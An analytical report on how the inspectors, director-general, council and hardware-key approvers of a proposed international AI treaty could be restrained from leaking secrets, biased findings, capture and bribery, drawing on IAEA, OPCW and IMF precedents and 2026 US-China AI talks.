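# Constraining the inspectors and administrators of an international AI treaty

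## What an AI treaty body would do, and how it could harm those it governs

In this report, an international AI treaty means an agreement among states to limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems, with a standing body to check compliance. No such treaty is in force. Supporters usually fear either that some developer will build a system nobody can control or that states racing for military advantage will skip precautions they would otherwise take. In both cases a promise is of little use unless others can check it, so most serious proposals include inspectors, people to direct them, and people to decide how to respond to their reports. This report is about what would restrain those people, who would hold considerable power over laboratories, data centres and governments.

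The closest existing models for an AI treaty body are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). AI treaty proposals, including two full treaty texts published in 2025, borrow freely from both.

### Who does what in an ordinary year

A regulated actor is anyone the treaty binds or inspects, such as a state, an AI developer, an owner of AI chips or a researcher. The governance layer is the people, bodies and devices that run the treaty. Nobody has yet run one for AI, so any account of what it would do in an ordinary year combines what nuclear and chemical inspectors already do with what AI proposals would add.

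At the start of each year, a company that owns more than a threshold number of AI chips would declare how many it has, of what type, and where. A developer would declare the training runs it plans (the long computations that produce models) and how much computing each will use. The inspectorate, meaning the staff who visit sites, check declarations and report on compliance, would compare these declarations with chip makers' sales records, electricity use and satellite pictures. Inspectors would then visit sites to count racks, check seals and cameras, read usage logs and question engineers, mostly at sites the owners had declared and on dates they knew about. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where somebody suspects a violation, would be rarer and more hostile.

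The director-general would head the permanent staff, hire inspectors, plan visits, sign reports, and decide which discrepancies are clerical errors and which go to the council. That last decision is a large part of the job's power, because a discrepancy can become a case only if it reaches the council.

The executive council is a small body of member states that oversees the staff and makes the main decisions. The OPCW's council has 41 members and the IAEA's board has 35. The council would meet a few times a year to approve the budget, hear the director-general, and vote on whether a state has broken the treaty and what to do about it. Technical rule-setters would work alongside it to revise the limits on computing, because a cap that was tight when the states signed becomes loose as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

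Some proposals give technical keys to a group with no real counterpart in the nuclear or chemical agencies. Engineers have proposed a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a secure component on an AI chip that can prove how the chip is used or enforce rules on it. The rules that a flexHEG enforces on its own chip are its ruleset, which might, for example, cap the number of chips that can work together on a single job. Any change to the ruleset must be signed with a cryptographic key, a secret number that produces signatures the chip can check. A state or bloc whose signature is required is an approver. In a quiet year, approvers might only examine one or two updates and sign or decline them. They would still hold the most direct power in the arrangement, because enough of them acting together could stop a data centre's chips remotely, whereas an inspector can only report on the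 data centre.

### Protection from rivals and protection from the regime

States and companies would join such a treaty to gain protection from one another. A government wants assurance that its rival is not secretly training a forbidden system, and a developer that has accepted a limit wants to know that its competitors are bound by it too. Once the treaty exists, they also need protection from the people who inspect and administer it. A treaty could provide either protection without the other. Inspectors with unlimited access and no discipline would catch cheats but also ruin honest firms, while inspectors who were bound to secrecy but had no right to enter any site would do no harm but would not find any violations.

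In a hypothetical case, a company runs a data centre with 50,000 AI chips and has declared that it uses them to serve existing models to customers. Analysts in a rival state notice that the building draws much more electricity at night than it did in spring, which could mean an undeclared training run or a large contract for overnight data processing. The rival asks for a challenge inspection, the council agrees, and inspectors arrive two days later. To find out which explanation is right, they need to see how the chips are connected (large training runs need dense, fast links), the logs of recent jobs, and probably some code and a sample of the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

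If the company was cheating, the inspection has served the treaty's purpose, but if it was complying, outsiders have now learned the layout of its cluster, some of the methods that make it efficient, and its security arrangements. One inspector loyal to the rival's intelligence service is enough to turn a procedural request into espionage. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The rival can also do harm without stealing anything. If the visit idles all 50,000 chips for three days, at an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, it costs the company 7.2 million dollars. The rival can then raise a new suspicion in the week before the company's next product launch.

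Every limit on what inspectors may see helps a cheat as much as an honest firm. If this company may withhold its job logs as commercially sensitive, so may a company running a prohibited training job, and inspectors visit because nobody can know beforehand which kind a company is. So the power to inspect, which protects the rival from the company, also exposes the company to the inspectors and to whoever can influence them.

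Reciprocity reduces this problem somewhat, because the rival has data centres too, and its officials will consider how the rules they argue for would apply to their own inspections. But this only works between parties with about the same amount to hide. A state with few chips and no leading developer loses little from intrusive inspection and might gain a great deal from it.

### The harms in question

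The data-centre case already contains a few of the harms that a governance layer can do. Others need more people, or more time:

- Inspectors or officials may steal or leak secrets, whether for money, out of loyalty to a government, or because somebody broke into the agency's own computers.
- Findings may be biased. Evidence about computing is often ambiguous, and an official who wants a particular answer can reach it without inventing anything.
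- Enforcement may be selective even where the findings are accurate, with the council pursuing a weak member's late declaration and leaving a strong member's hidden cluster for the next meeting.
- The mandate may widen. A body that began by watching a few enormous training runs asks for reports on medium-sized ones, then for advance sight of research papers.
- Whoever can order a shutdown, or sign one, can threaten it. If hospitals and banks in some country depend on chips that foreign approvers can disable, the approvers have a lever in disputes that have nothing to do with AI.
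- Plain carelessness can do damage: a faulty ruleset that disables chips which broke no rule, or an inspector's laptop that carries malware into a secure network.
- Governments may turn treaty powers on their own citizens. A state that must watch chip owners and researchers in order to comply acquires registers, search powers and a respectable reason to use both. In this case the danger comes from a member state rather than from the international staff.

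Some of these harms are much easier for the victim to notice than others. A company would notice a shutdown within minutes, but it may never discover a leak, and a right to complain or claim compensation is of little use if it does not know what it has lost.

### The transparency-security trade-off

The danger to secrets may also prevent a treaty from being made at all. "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, makes the general argument about weapons. Two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to keep the same balance between them with fewer weapons, yet states have seldom done so. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough about a state's arms to assure the other side of its compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both. They found evidence for this in the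 interwar competition among the great powers, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War, where UN inspectors gathered information that was also useful to Iraq's enemies. By their count, the three episodes account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming in two centuries.

A deal is possible only if *a* ≤ *s*, where *a* is the least transparency that would let the other side detect cheating in time to respond, and *s* is the most transparency the inspected state can allow before what it reveals becomes more dangerous than having no agreement. Goodwill does not help when *a* is larger than *s*, because any inspection strict enough to reassure the rival would also reveal enough to leave the inspected state in more danger than if there were no agreement.

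For AI, *a* seems too high and *s* too low. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) named two obstacles to AI arms control that closely match this problem: cheating is hard to detect in a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which raises *a*, and states are unwilling to disclose their capabilities, which keeps *s* low. Copying makes matters worse, because a rival that obtains a model's weights has the model itself, whereas a rival that learns the location of a missile silo can target the silo but doesn't gain a missile.

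The situation may be less bleak than this. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a treaty that limits only the scale of training may need fairly coarse facts (how many chips there are, how they are connected and how long they run), which inspectors can check without seeing the weights. That keeps *a* down, at least until better algorithms let small clusters do what only large ones can do now.

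Who carries out the inspection also matters. A rival learns whatever its own officers learn, but it may receive only a verdict from an international inspectorate, so the inspected state can safely show more. Using an international inspectorate raises *s* only as far as the inspected state believes that the inspectors will keep what they learn confidential and that nobody else is directing them. Restraints on the governance layer therefore probably help determine whether there is any range of inspection on which rivals could agree.

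### Where matters stood at the end of 2026

The United States and China were not close to testing this in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. War on the Rocks noted that neither arrangement comes with verification or enforcement, or would restrain AI development in either country. It classed them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make misunderstanding between rivals less likely, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. States can easily drop such measures. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, provides for. Because an incident channel has no inspectors, it creates almost none of the dangers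 listed above, but it also doesn't settle the suspicions that inspectors are meant to resolve.

Little verifiable information emerged in the autumn. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

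Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their main result on AI was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would severely test the trade-off, because an inspector would need to look inside a military chain of command to confirm that a person had approved a strike.

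*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. It is unclear whether the round produced anything. On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called for closer coordination on AI safety, but 聯合新聞網's account of his speech, *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸*, mentions no result from November.

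The United States clearly opposed binding limits. Trump told the APEC leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" and that he would not allow anything to control or stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China's position is less clear. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, as reported in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In these statements, neither Guo nor Xi refused limits outright as Trump did, but neither proposed a cap on development or offered to admit inspectors, so China came no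 closer to a binding slowdown. The rivalry also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

Within the United States, outside checks did get deadlines that winter. On 3 December the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed, under an accord with the administration, to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that each company would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor whom the company picks and pays is unlikely to spy for a foreign rival, but may be too friendly to the company.

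## Why inspectors and administrators stray from their mandate or are captured

States can't inspect one another's data centres by committee, so they have to hire people to read the declarations, visit the sites and interpret evidence such as an unusual electricity bill. Principal-agent theory is the usual account of what can go wrong when a principal delegates a task to an agent with its own interests and information. Economists first applied the theory to cases like shareholders and managers, and political scientists later applied it to legislatures, government agencies and international organisations.

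### From delegation to slack

Member states would give the inspectors of an AI treaty a task and the authority to carry it out. The inspectors would enter buildings that the states' own officials can't enter, and learn things those officials don't know. If the inspectors reported no violation, a council member reading the report couldn't tell whether they had looked hard and found nothing, barely looked, or found a violation and kept quiet about it. Inspectors who understood this would have some freedom to do what they prefer instead of what their mandate requires.

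Agency slack occurs when an agent uses that freedom in ways the principal does not want. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) divides it into shirking, where the agent puts in as little effort as possible, and slippage, where the agent shifts policy towards its own preferences. An inspector who ticks boxes at forty sites instead of tracing cables at ten is shirking. It is slippage when an inspector who thinks all large training runs are wrong writes up every ambiguous log as a violation.

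They also distinguished discretion from autonomy. Discretion is the leeway that a principal grants on purpose by setting a goal and leaving the method open. Autonomy is the room for manoeuvre that the agent actually has once the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. Conversely, if a treaty prescribed every step of a visit in a manual but nobody checked whether inspectors followed it, they would have little discretion and a lot of autonomy.

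Under Hawkins and colleagues' definition, a principal must be able to both grant authority and take it back. States are therefore the principals of an inspectorate, but AI companies are not, however much they spend on lobbying. A company can still press its government to instruct the inspectors, or approach them directly. Either can lead to capture, in which an oversight body is steered away from its mandate and towards the interests of a party it oversees or of one powerful member.

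In arms inspection, the principals are also the ones being inspected, a complication that is much weaker with shareholders and managers. Each state would like inspectors to be diligent abroad and lenient at home. One member may have privately requested what another regards as slack, and an inspectorate that satisfies all its members is not necessarily doing its job. The treaty's written mandate is therefore a better standard for judging whether inspectors have strayed than the members' current wishes.

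Researchers disagree about whether these problems are worse for international bodies than for national ones. The economist Roland Vaubel argued in *Principal-Agent Problems in International Organizations* (2006) that they are, because the chain of delegation is so long. Voters elect a parliament, which supervises a government, which sends a delegate, who supervises the staff. Control weakens at each link, and the people along the chain have little reason to restore it. Suppose 40 states share an inspectorate's costs equally, and one of them could spend $1 million on an investigation that would save the inspectorate $10 million. The members as a group would benefit, but that state's share of the saving is only $250,000, so it leaves the investigation to others. Vaubel expected international officials to use the resulting freedom to enlarge their budgets and influence. Hawkins and colleagues,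 however, concluded that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design internationally than domestically, and that some international bodies are controlled much more tightly than others.

### Officials who go wrong while following the rules

Much of this reasoning assumes that officials want something for themselves. Barnett and Finnemore objected in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that the theory needs to specify in advance what the agent wants, and that nobody has a good way to do so for international bodies. A lawyer has a business and interests before taking on a particular client, but states create an international organisation and write its mission, so it isn't obvious where its separate interests would come from. The usual guess, that bureaucrats want more money and a wider remit, fits some cases badly. For example, many officials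 at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the enlargement of their own organisations.

Barnett and Finnemore, following the sociologist Max Weber, looked instead to bureaucratic culture. Officials have authority because they apply impersonal rules and know things that outsiders don't, which gives them power even when they have no selfish aims. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee, for instance, strongly affects what happens to thousands of people. AI inspectors would have similar power in defining "training run". They would have to decide whether it covers later adjustments to a finished model, or a thousand small jobs that share their results, and their answer would determine which companies the treaty binds.

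The same rules and expertise can also lead an organisation to defeat its own stated purpose. Barnett and Finnemore described five ways this happens, and each is fairly easy to imagine in an AI inspectorate.

- Procedures may become ends in themselves. UN officials held elections in troubled countries because elections were the recognised sign of success, even where the officials themselves thought them premature. AI inspectors with a good procedure for counting chips might go on counting them after developers had learned to train dangerous models on far fewer.
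- Officials may apply general rules where local facts differ. In the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s the International Monetary Fund (IMF) prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, much as it had in Latin America, to governments that had not overspent. It later admitted that this had made matters worse. An inspector who learned the job at one company's data centres might take another company's unusual network for evidence of cheating.
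- Exceptions may become normal. The refugee agency once insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and safely, but over the years, many observers say, it lowered that barrier step by step. An inspector who lets a company send its logs a day late, for a good reason, may have successors who don't expect the logs that week.
- Staff may lose touch with the world outside. The anthropologist James Ferguson found that the World Bank's description of Lesotho bore little resemblance to the country historians and geographers knew, but that it presented exactly the problems the Bank knew how to solve.
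- Departments may have incompatible ideas of the mission. The refugee agency's lawyers defended refugees' rights while its regional offices were readier to risk returning people if this would help a peace agreement. In an AI inspectorate, security officers who want to lock every finding away would clash with scientists who want to publish.

These examples are illustrations, not a statistical test, and Barnett and Finnemore said that the features of bureaucracy make such behaviour more likely but not inevitable. They expected it to be worst where the mission is vague, the staff share a strong professional outlook, and the organization gets little outside feedback. An AI inspectorate would be especially short of feedback, because inspectors who missed a hidden cluster would hear nothing afterwards, just as they would after visiting an honest site.

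If inspectors stray through sincere error as well as dishonesty, the two problems need different remedies. A bonus for honest reporting would not correct an inspector who sincerely believes a mistaken report. Outside reviewers with different training, or an expiry date on each procedure, would probably help more.

### Serving members who disagree

Even a selfless director-general has to decide whose instructions to follow when member states disagree. Her freedom to choose depends on how far apart the states are and how many votes it takes to overrule her. Suppose three states sit on the council and want 20, 50 and 80 challenge inspections a year, and each prefers numbers closer to its own. The director-general plans 70. If the council must be unanimous to overrule her, her plan stands, because the state that wants 80 will veto any cut and the state that wants 20 will veto any increase. The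 same is true of any number from 20 to 80. If two votes are enough, only a plan of 50 would stand, because two of the states would vote to move any other number towards 50. If the states instead wanted 48, 50 and 52, she could choose only a number from 48 to 52, even under the unanimity rule.

So when the council is divided and its voting rule is demanding, the director-general is freer from the council as a body. Individual states also have more reason to lobby her. A state that can't win a vote for 25 inspections can approach her privately and offer staff on loan, satellite pictures or support for a second term. A powerful member can also threaten her job. In 2002, the United States led the removal of José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW. If the council had settled on 50 inspections, a state would have much less to gain from approaching her privately, because she could not grant the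 favour without defying a clear instruction.

One possible answer is for states to give up some control deliberately. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, questioned whether the principal-agent relationship describes international courts. A trustee, in her sense, is someone whom states choose for their reputation and professional standing, and who uses their own judgement to decide on behalf of others. Threats to cut the budget or rewrite the mandate have less effect on such a person. A treaty could appoint an appeals panel on these terms, and perhaps its director-general too. But states would find a trustee's honest mistakes hard to correct, and they might not agree to let someone they cannot easily dismiss make binding decisions about the technology they care most about.

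### How one member steers the IMF

The best evidence about private pressure on an international staff comes from the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble on conditions such as ceilings on public debt. The United States has only about 17 per cent of the votes, yet it often gets its way. *Controlling Institutions* (Stone 2011) explains this by two sets of rules. Under the formal rules, which apply in ordinary times, the staff run the lending, but informal rules allow the leading state to take control when the stakes are high. The other large members tolerate this if it doesn't happen too often, because without that control the United States would have more reason to bypass the IMF.

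*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) indicates that secrecy at the IMF mostly kept members other than the United States uninformed, which should worry anyone designing a confidential inspectorate. The managing director brings a finished loan package to the executive board, which can't amend it and almost always approves it unanimously. Board members don't see the confidential briefs that staff take into negotiations or the reports they bring back. The United States could still follow and take part in negotiations, although these arrangements appear to protect staff from political interference. It has more diplomats and better sources than any other member, and the IMF's headquarters are in Washington. The American director on the board routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travelled, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved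 in negotiations over Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and Korea.

An AI inspectorate would have to keep many of its findings from most council members, for good reasons. A member with reconnaissance satellites, a large intelligence service and friendly chip makers would still learn a good deal. Withholding findings from the council could therefore increase the strongest member's influence, unless someone also restricts and records that member's private contacts with the inspectorate's staff.

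Stone tested his explanation on IMF records covering 96 countries from 1992 to 2002. He measured the scope of a borrower's conditions by counting how many of 19 categories applied at each review. If the United States was doing favours for governments it valued, those governments should have received lighter conditions, but only when they needed the money badly enough to ask for a favour. He used US foreign aid to measure how much the United States valued a country. Among financially vulnerable borrowers with capable administrations, an increase of one standard deviation in US aid was associated with a reduction of one third in the scope of the conditions. Among borrowers under little pressure, this reduction disappeared, and for some of them more aid was associated with broader conditions. In countries that received no US aid, vulnerability had no effect on the scope of the conditions.

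This pattern is more persuasive than a simple link between aid and easy terms. Aid recipients might get easy terms in general because of some unmeasured merit, but it is hard to see why that merit would matter only when they were vulnerable.

Stone also used the records to test the theory, which Vaubel had helped to develop, that bureaucrats try to expand their own power. If IMF officials wanted as much influence as possible, they should have imposed the most conditions on governments that were desperate for a loan. But eager borrowers accepted no more conditions than reluctant ones. Stone concluded that people had greatly overstated the dangers of an autonomous IMF, and that the danger in delegating power is that the strongest state will capture the organisation. Lending in the 1990s differs from inspecting data centres, so this can't settle what AI inspectors would do. But it suggests that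 a treaty's designers should restrict the most powerful members' informal dealings with the staff, as well as controlling the staff themselves.

Powerful members also bring domestic interests into the organisation. *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (2016), a review of the research, concluded that a focus on states alone misses much of what politicians, officials, interest groups and voters do. *Domestic Interests, International Bargaining, and IMF Lending* (Breen, 2010) attributed differences in the size of IMF loans largely to domestic political conflict in five powerful members: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. In separate work, Breen argued that these five cooperate to lighten a borrower's conditions when they stand to lose money in that country. *Lobbying for Conditionality* (Park and Stone) found that IMF programmes tended to contain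 more financial conditions when US financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, though this association doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the conditions. An AI developer that wanted a competitor inspected more closely could likewise lobby its own government to press for this through the government's seat on the council.

Scholars disagree about what gives the IMF's staff their freedom. Lisa Martin, another political scientist, attributed it to disagreement among the main shareholders, much as in the example of the three council members. Stone attributed it to the shareholders' agreement about long-term aims, which makes them willing to delegate. These claims are probably compatible, because states delegate broad powers when they expect to want similar things, and the staff gain further freedom when the states disagree about a particular case. Stone contrasted the IMF with the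 World Trade Organization, whose members gave it much less authority because conflicts over trade are lasting.

That is discouraging for an AI treaty, since the conflict between the United States and China over AI seems likely to last. The two would presumably delegate little, or insist on private means of control. Informal influence would also work differently with two leading states. Stone found that where no single member dominates, as in the European Union, the major members share informal influence and bargain over it. In an AI treaty, the United States and China might quietly overlook each other's lesser violations while the inspectors pursue everyone else's.

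### The price of an honest report

A company or a state that can't influence the council may try to bribe the inspector. Jean Tirole, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), modelled this with a principal, a supervisor and a supervised party, which in a treaty would be the council, the inspector and, say, an AI company. The inspector sometimes obtains hard evidence about the company, which he can hide but can't forge. The council sees only what he passes on, so the company may pay him to report that he found nothing. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), applied the model to the capture of regulatory agencies. They assumed that a company has to reward an official indirectly, for example with a later job or a consultancy, which costs the company more than it is worth to the official.

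In simplified form, let *S* be what concealment is worth to the inspected party, and let *k* be the share of a bribe that reaches the inspector. The party will pay at most *S*, which is worth *kS* to the inspector. If the council pays him a reward *w* for reporting a violation, he reports honestly only if

*w* ≥ *kS*.

Rewards alone can't keep inspectors honest when a company has $1 billion at stake. Suppose that an undisturbed training run, together with the penalties avoided, is worth that much to the company, and that the inspector receives a tenth of the value of any bribe. Then *w*, the reward for one report, must be at least $100 million, which is roughly the OPCW's annual spending. Such a reward would also undermine the assumption that nobody forges evidence. Computer logs are not hard to alter, and someone who could earn $100 million per violation would have a strong reason to fabricate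 one, or to threaten an honest company with doing so.

The council can work on the other terms. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches an inspector who took a bribe, and *L* what he then loses in career, pension and liberty, expressed in money. Let *q* be the chance that the violation comes to light by another route even if he stays silent, so that buying his silence is worth only (1 − *q*)*S*. The condition becomes

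*w* + *pL* ≥ *k*(1 − *q*)*S*.

With *p* at one half and *L* at $5 million, the threat of punishment is worth $2.5 million, far less than a $100 million bribe. If satellites, whistleblowers and chip makers' records together give a 90 per cent chance of exposure by another route, the right-hand side falls to $10 million. If the treaty also bars inspectors from later jobs with companies they have inspected, and checks their finances, *k* might fall from 0.1 to 0.02. The right-hand side is then $2 million, and the inspector stays honest without any bonus. These inputs are guesses, but under them each measure by itself leaves the bribe several times larger than the threatened punishment, while the combination is enough to deter the inspector from taking it.

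Laffont and Tirole also concluded that the principal should reduce what is at stake in the supervisor's report. Lower penalties would do this but would also make cheating more attractive. A treaty could partly avoid this problem by having a single adverse report trigger a second inspection by other people instead of an immediate shutdown.

The model omits two important risks. First, a government can influence its inspector without paying him. If it can threaten his family or appeal to his patriotism, it may sway him while spending almost nothing, and *k* could then easily exceed 1. Second, the reward *w* does not deter theft. An inspector can report every violation, collect every bonus, and still sell the company's secrets to its rival. Only *p* and *L* deter him from selling them, so it matters how much any one inspector has to sell.

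### What a second inspector adds

Laffont and David Martimort, in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), proposed dividing the supervisor's information between two regulators. A single regulator with all the information knows what his silence is worth to the company and can bargain for the full amount. When two regulators each have part of the information and report separately, neither knows what the other has found or will say. Each has less to offer, and the company can't be sure what it is buying from either. This makes bribery harder, and the principal can keep both regulators honest at a lower cost than one fully informed regulator would require.

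Sending two inspectors who both see everything is a cruder safeguard, which makes suppression less likely but leaks more likely. Suppose each inspector is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and that a corrupt inspector will both suppress a finding for money and leak secrets. With one inspector, the probability of suppression is 0.1, as is the probability of a leak. With two, both must be corrupt for a finding to be suppressed, so that probability falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but a leak takes only one corrupt inspector, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

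It is a strong assumption that two inspectors' chances of being corrupt are independent, because the same government may have recruited both, or the same intelligence service may have broken into the computers they share. If each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and the correlation between them is *r*, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 0.19 − 0.09*r*.

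| Arrangement | Chance that a finding is suppressed | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two, independent | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| Two, fully correlated | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When corruption is fully correlated, so that either all the inspectors are corrupt or none are, a second inspector adds expense but no protection. Recruiting inspectors from rival states, or sending parallel national teams, reduces the correlation and makes it less likely that findings are suppressed, but it also makes it more likely that someone on the inspection staff has a reason to leak confidential information.

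The second inspector lowers the risk of suppression by exactly as much as he raises the risk of a leak (0.09 each way in the independent case). But an inspector can leak on any visit, and can suppress a finding only where there is a violation to find. If one visit in 20 involves a real violation, a suppressed finding has to be at least 20 times as harmful as a leak for the second inspector to be worth having. It may easily be that harmful if the violation is secretly building a system nobody can control, but it almost certainly isn't if the violation is a late declaration of a few hundred chips.

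Showing the inspectors different information can improve on this, but only if the information is divided in the right way. Suppose that in the data centre with 50,000 chips, one inspector examines the cabling and electricity records while the other reads the job logs. If either set of facts is enough to expose a forbidden training run, both inspectors must be corrupt to hide it, and the chance of that is still 0.01. A single leak now reveals only half as much. But if the council needs both sets of facts to establish a violation, one corrupt inspector can block the finding, and the chance of suppression rises to 0.19. The treaty should therefore divide the work so that either inspector can expose a violation alone, but neither sees enough to be of much use to a thief.

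### Controls set beforehand and controls applied afterwards

Inspectors' behaviour depends partly on controls that states set before the work begins. Hawkins and colleagues listed screening, monitoring and sanctions as ways principals constrain their agents. States screen by choosing staff with suitable skills and loyalties, and they can write rules in advance about who may enter a site and who must countersign a report. Afterwards, they can audit inspectors, dismiss them or cut their budgets. All of these controls use resources, even when the agent would have behaved perfectly without them, and Hawkins and colleagues counted those resources among the losses from delegation.

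How much the treaty should rely on controls set beforehand and how much on review afterwards depends on whether the harm is reversible. If the staff reach a biased conclusion, another team can re-examine the evidence and the council can withdraw the accusation. Nobody can recall a leaked model, so an investigation after the leak protects the victim only by deterring future leaks. The treaty therefore has to rely mainly on controls set beforehand to prevent theft. But states can't foresee everything when they write the rules, and someone has to review the staff's work afterwards to catch the kind of gradual drift that Barnett and Finnemore described.

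Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two kinds of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, to find problems and discourage new ones. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and complain, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress, which critics accused of neglecting oversight, had sensibly preferred fire alarms. The people an agency harms have the strongest reason to notice, and they bear most of the burden of monitoring.

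Under an AI treaty, complaints would expose a needless shutdown, but not a leak that the victim never discovers. They are even less likely to expose bribery. When an inspector takes a bribe to suppress a finding, neither the inspector nor the briber has a reason to complain, and the other treaty members, who are harmed, don't know there was anything to find. A company that is cheating can also misuse the complaints process by complaining about every visit to delay the next.

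Routine audits therefore have to cover the abuses that nobody present will report. Suppose auditors repeat one inspection in ten, chosen at random, and always detect a suppressed finding. An inspector who suppresses a single finding has a 10 per cent chance of exposure. If he does it once a year for five years, the chance rises to about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). This is useful but still below the 50 per cent assumed in the bribery example, and real auditors would miss some cases. Repeating inspections would also expose the same secrets to more people, so auditors should recheck sealed records instead where possible.

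### When somebody has shown capture

Governments that dislike a finding will often say that a rival has captured the inspectorate, and sometimes they will be right. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars too often inferred capture merely because a regulated industry had benefited. Under their stricter test, the accuser needs a model of the public interest that evidence could count against, and must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the special interest. The accuser must also show that the special interest intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

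Suppose an AI inspectorate visits Chinese data centres 40 times in a year and American ones 20 times. These counts alone do not show that it has strayed from its mandate or been captured. If the treaty requires visits in proportion to declared chips, and China has declared twice as many, the inspectors have followed their mandate. If the two countries have declared the same number, the inspectors have departed from it, but perhaps because the Chinese declarations contained more errors. Anyone alleging capture still needs evidence that the United States sought the imbalance and helped cause it, such as messages to the director-general, a threat to withhold money, or a change in the schedule immediately after a private meeting.

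By this standard, Stone's case about the IMF is good but incomplete. He documented access and intervention by American officials, and the timing of the lighter conditions fits his account. His case is weakest in its model of the public interest. Critics have argued that many IMF conditions were intrusive or harmful, and if so, a borrower that escaped some of them through American influence may have ended up with a better programme. Stone's evidence still supports the claim that the United States obtained unequal treatment, but the claim that this made the lending worse needs separate evidence. Departures from the mandate would be easier to identify under an AI treaty that stated measurable duties, such as inspection visits in proportion to the number of chips, because observers would not first have to agree on what good AI policy is.

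Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or with a replacement, from weak capture, in which regulation serves the public less well than it should but is still better than nothing. States that find a biased inspection schedule should correct it and discipline those responsible. They would have reason to leave or replace the treaty only if the bias made inspection worse than no inspection, for instance because one member was using inspections mainly to collect secrets.

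No one can apply the test without evidence, so inspectors and the director-general could log every contact with a government or company about a pending case and record their reasons for choosing each site. The logs could be sealed, provided an auditor outside the director-general's control could open them. Without them, a state that suspected private pressure would have to rely on leaks and guesswork, and an honest director-general would have little evidence to rebut the accusation.

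## Dividing power between a council, a director and the member states

Contact logs and audits are useful only if somebody reads them and has the authority and the will to act on them. National constitutions usually try to secure this by dividing power among several offices that watch one another. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that people lose their liberty when one person or body makes the laws, carries them out and judges disputes under them. James Madison added in Federalist No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US constitution, that a written division of functions would not hold by itself, because officials try to extend their power. He argued that each office needs the legal means to resist the others, and that the people who hold it need personal motives to do so.

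Madison wanted a government that could control the governed and would also have to control itself, and the designers of an AI treaty want something similar. Both treaty texts published in 2025 divide the work between a council and a director-general with a technical staff. But an international body lacks several things that made Madison's scheme plausible.

### Where the constitutional analogy is weak

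Madison considered elections the main control on government, and dividing power among offices a supplement to them. A treaty body has no electorate. A researcher who thinks its inspectors are abusing their powers can vote only against her own government, which is one member among many. Treaty bodies also often lack a court that can rule that an office has exceeded its powers.

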